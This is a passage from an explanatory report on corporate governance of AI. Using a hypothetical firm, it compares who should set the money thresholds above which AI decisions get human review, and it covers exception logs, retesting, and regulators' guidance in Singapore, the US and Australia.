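Corrin could let its board, its executives or its business units set the line, or it could have no line. The table compares these four arrangements, assuming the board would set the line at $1m.

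| Arrangement | $200m acquisition | $400,000 seal contract | 40,000 refunds of $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board sets a number | Reviewed | Not reviewed | Missed, unless the rule adds payments together |
| Board sets a risk appetite; executives set numbers | Reviewed, but by executives who may want the deal | Reviewed if the possible loss justifies it | Sampled, with a limit on the total |
| Business units set their own lines | The finance team decides whether to check its own memo | Well-informed line, set by people whom review slows down | Staff know the returns policy but may not see the total risk |
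| No fixed line, only professional judgement | Probably read closely, but confident errors may pass | Depends on how busy the manager is | Nobody looks at a payment, so nobody exercises judgement |

A single threshold set by the board is easy to understand and hard for a manager to reinterpret. It works for the acquisition, but directors who meet every two months can't keep adjusting it for decisions about seals and refunds.

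If the board sets a risk appetite, the executives have to turn it into numbers. In the earlier example of 1,000 purchases a year, an error costs $100,000 on any of the 50 large purchases and $2,000 on any of the 950 small ones. With a 4% error rate and no review, Corrin loses an average of $276,000 a year. If the board will accept an average loss of $200,000, the executives can put the line between large and small purchases, because reviewing the large ones and catching half their errors reduces the loss to $176,000.

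If the error rate doubles, the loss rises to $352,000 even with the large purchases reviewed. Reviewing all the small ones as well would cost $570,000 and reduce the loss only to $276,000. No threshold can meet the board's limit, so the executives have to improve the AI or the reviewers, stop using the tool for some purchases, or ask the board to accept more risk.

This arrangement fails if the appetite is too vague to calculate with. The sample statement in Bank Director's *The Right Questions to Ask About AI in the Boardroom* expresses "a moderate appetite" for personalizing services with AI, provided this is transparent and respects customers' choices. That may help an executive reject a manipulative product, but no one could use a similar sentence about purchasing to decide whether to check a $400,000 contract. The appetite needn't be specific to AI, and the OCC doesn't ask banks for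 a separate one.

Singapore's financial regulator has proposed something close to this arrangement. Its draft guidelines hold boards and senior managers accountable for AI and call for an AI risk appetite and thresholds, according to Waystone's *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026). A designated control function has the final say on how to classify each use, according to Security Boulevard's *Singapore AI Risk Guidelines and Capital Resilience* (2026). That would make it harder for a department to label an important model a productivity tool. The industry group ASIFMA (2026) objects that the draft could impose full AI governance on low-impact internal tools. After the consultation closed in January 2026, the law firm Hogan Lovells described the final version as still pending.

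Business units know best where errors occur. Corrin's customer-service staff, for example, know which returns are suspicious. Professional judgement is the most flexible arrangement and may be enough for a small firm whose owner reads everything, but it is weak at catching errors that are confidently worded.

For Corrin, the second arrangement works best with two changes. First, the board should keep a short list of decisions whose AI output always needs review, including acquisitions and anything that could injure someone, and for each acquisition it should choose reviewers who don't answer to the executive proposing it. Second, business units should be free to set stricter thresholds than the executives do. The board would then set the risk appetite, the executives would set the thresholds and pay for the reviewers, and the units would run the reviews and report what went wrong. GARP (2026),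 an association of risk managers, similarly has boards approve the risk appetite, set limits on automated decisions and review failures.

### Changing the line and making exceptions

It should be easier to tighten the line than to relax it. Corrin's purchasing department could lower its own threshold from $250,000 to $100,000 in a day. To raise the threshold above $250,000, the executive in charge should need evidence and the agreement of a risk officer whose bonus doesn't depend on speed. Only the board should be able to change the risk appetite or take a decision off its list.

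The evidence should come from checking work that the rule would otherwise let through. *When Should Humans Step In?* recommends full reviews of a random sample, though this is not a finding, because the researchers used software in place of the human decision-maker. Corrin should add the results from its planted errors, because a clean record could mean either that the AI is accurate or that the reviewers are missing its mistakes.

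Such evidence is available only where someone can find out the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) makes this point about judging whether a machine has biased the people overseeing it. Corrin can check whether a refund decision was right but often can't do the same for an acquisition, so a good year with refunds is no reason to relax the review of acquisitions.

Small changes add up, as they did for the planning system in GRC Report's scenario. If Corrin raised a $250,000 threshold by 20% a year, it would reach about $1.5m after ten years, though no one had proposed a sixfold increase. Each proposed increase should therefore show the original figure as well as last year's.

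Exceptions need a log that someone reads. Each entry should give the decision, the amount, who asked for the exception, who granted it, the reason, and what checking replaced the review. The person who wants the deal shouldn't grant the exception. Corrin should later add how the decision turned out, and record forgotten reviews separately, because they are process failures rather than deliberate choices. If the purchasing department asks for 15 exceptions in a quarter and 12 are for repeat orders from the same supplier, the threshold is probably wrong for repeat orders, but if one manager asks for all 15, the threshold may be fine.

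How often to retest depends on how quickly evidence accumulates. The refund agent makes over 3,000 payments a month, so Corrin could check a sample monthly. Supplier comparisons might need a yearly test, and the acquisition review might need a rehearsal before each deal. A vendor's update, a new use for the tool or a serious error that a reviewer missed should prompt a new test at once. APRA expects boards to oversee monitoring with "clearly defined triggers", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *APRA calls for a step change in AI-related risk management and governance* (2026).

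Corrin could also give any increase in the threshold an expiry date. If the executives raised it from $250,000 to $400,000 for a year and nobody renewed the change, it would drop back to $250,000. Managers who disliked the extra reviews would then have a reason to collect the evidence on time.
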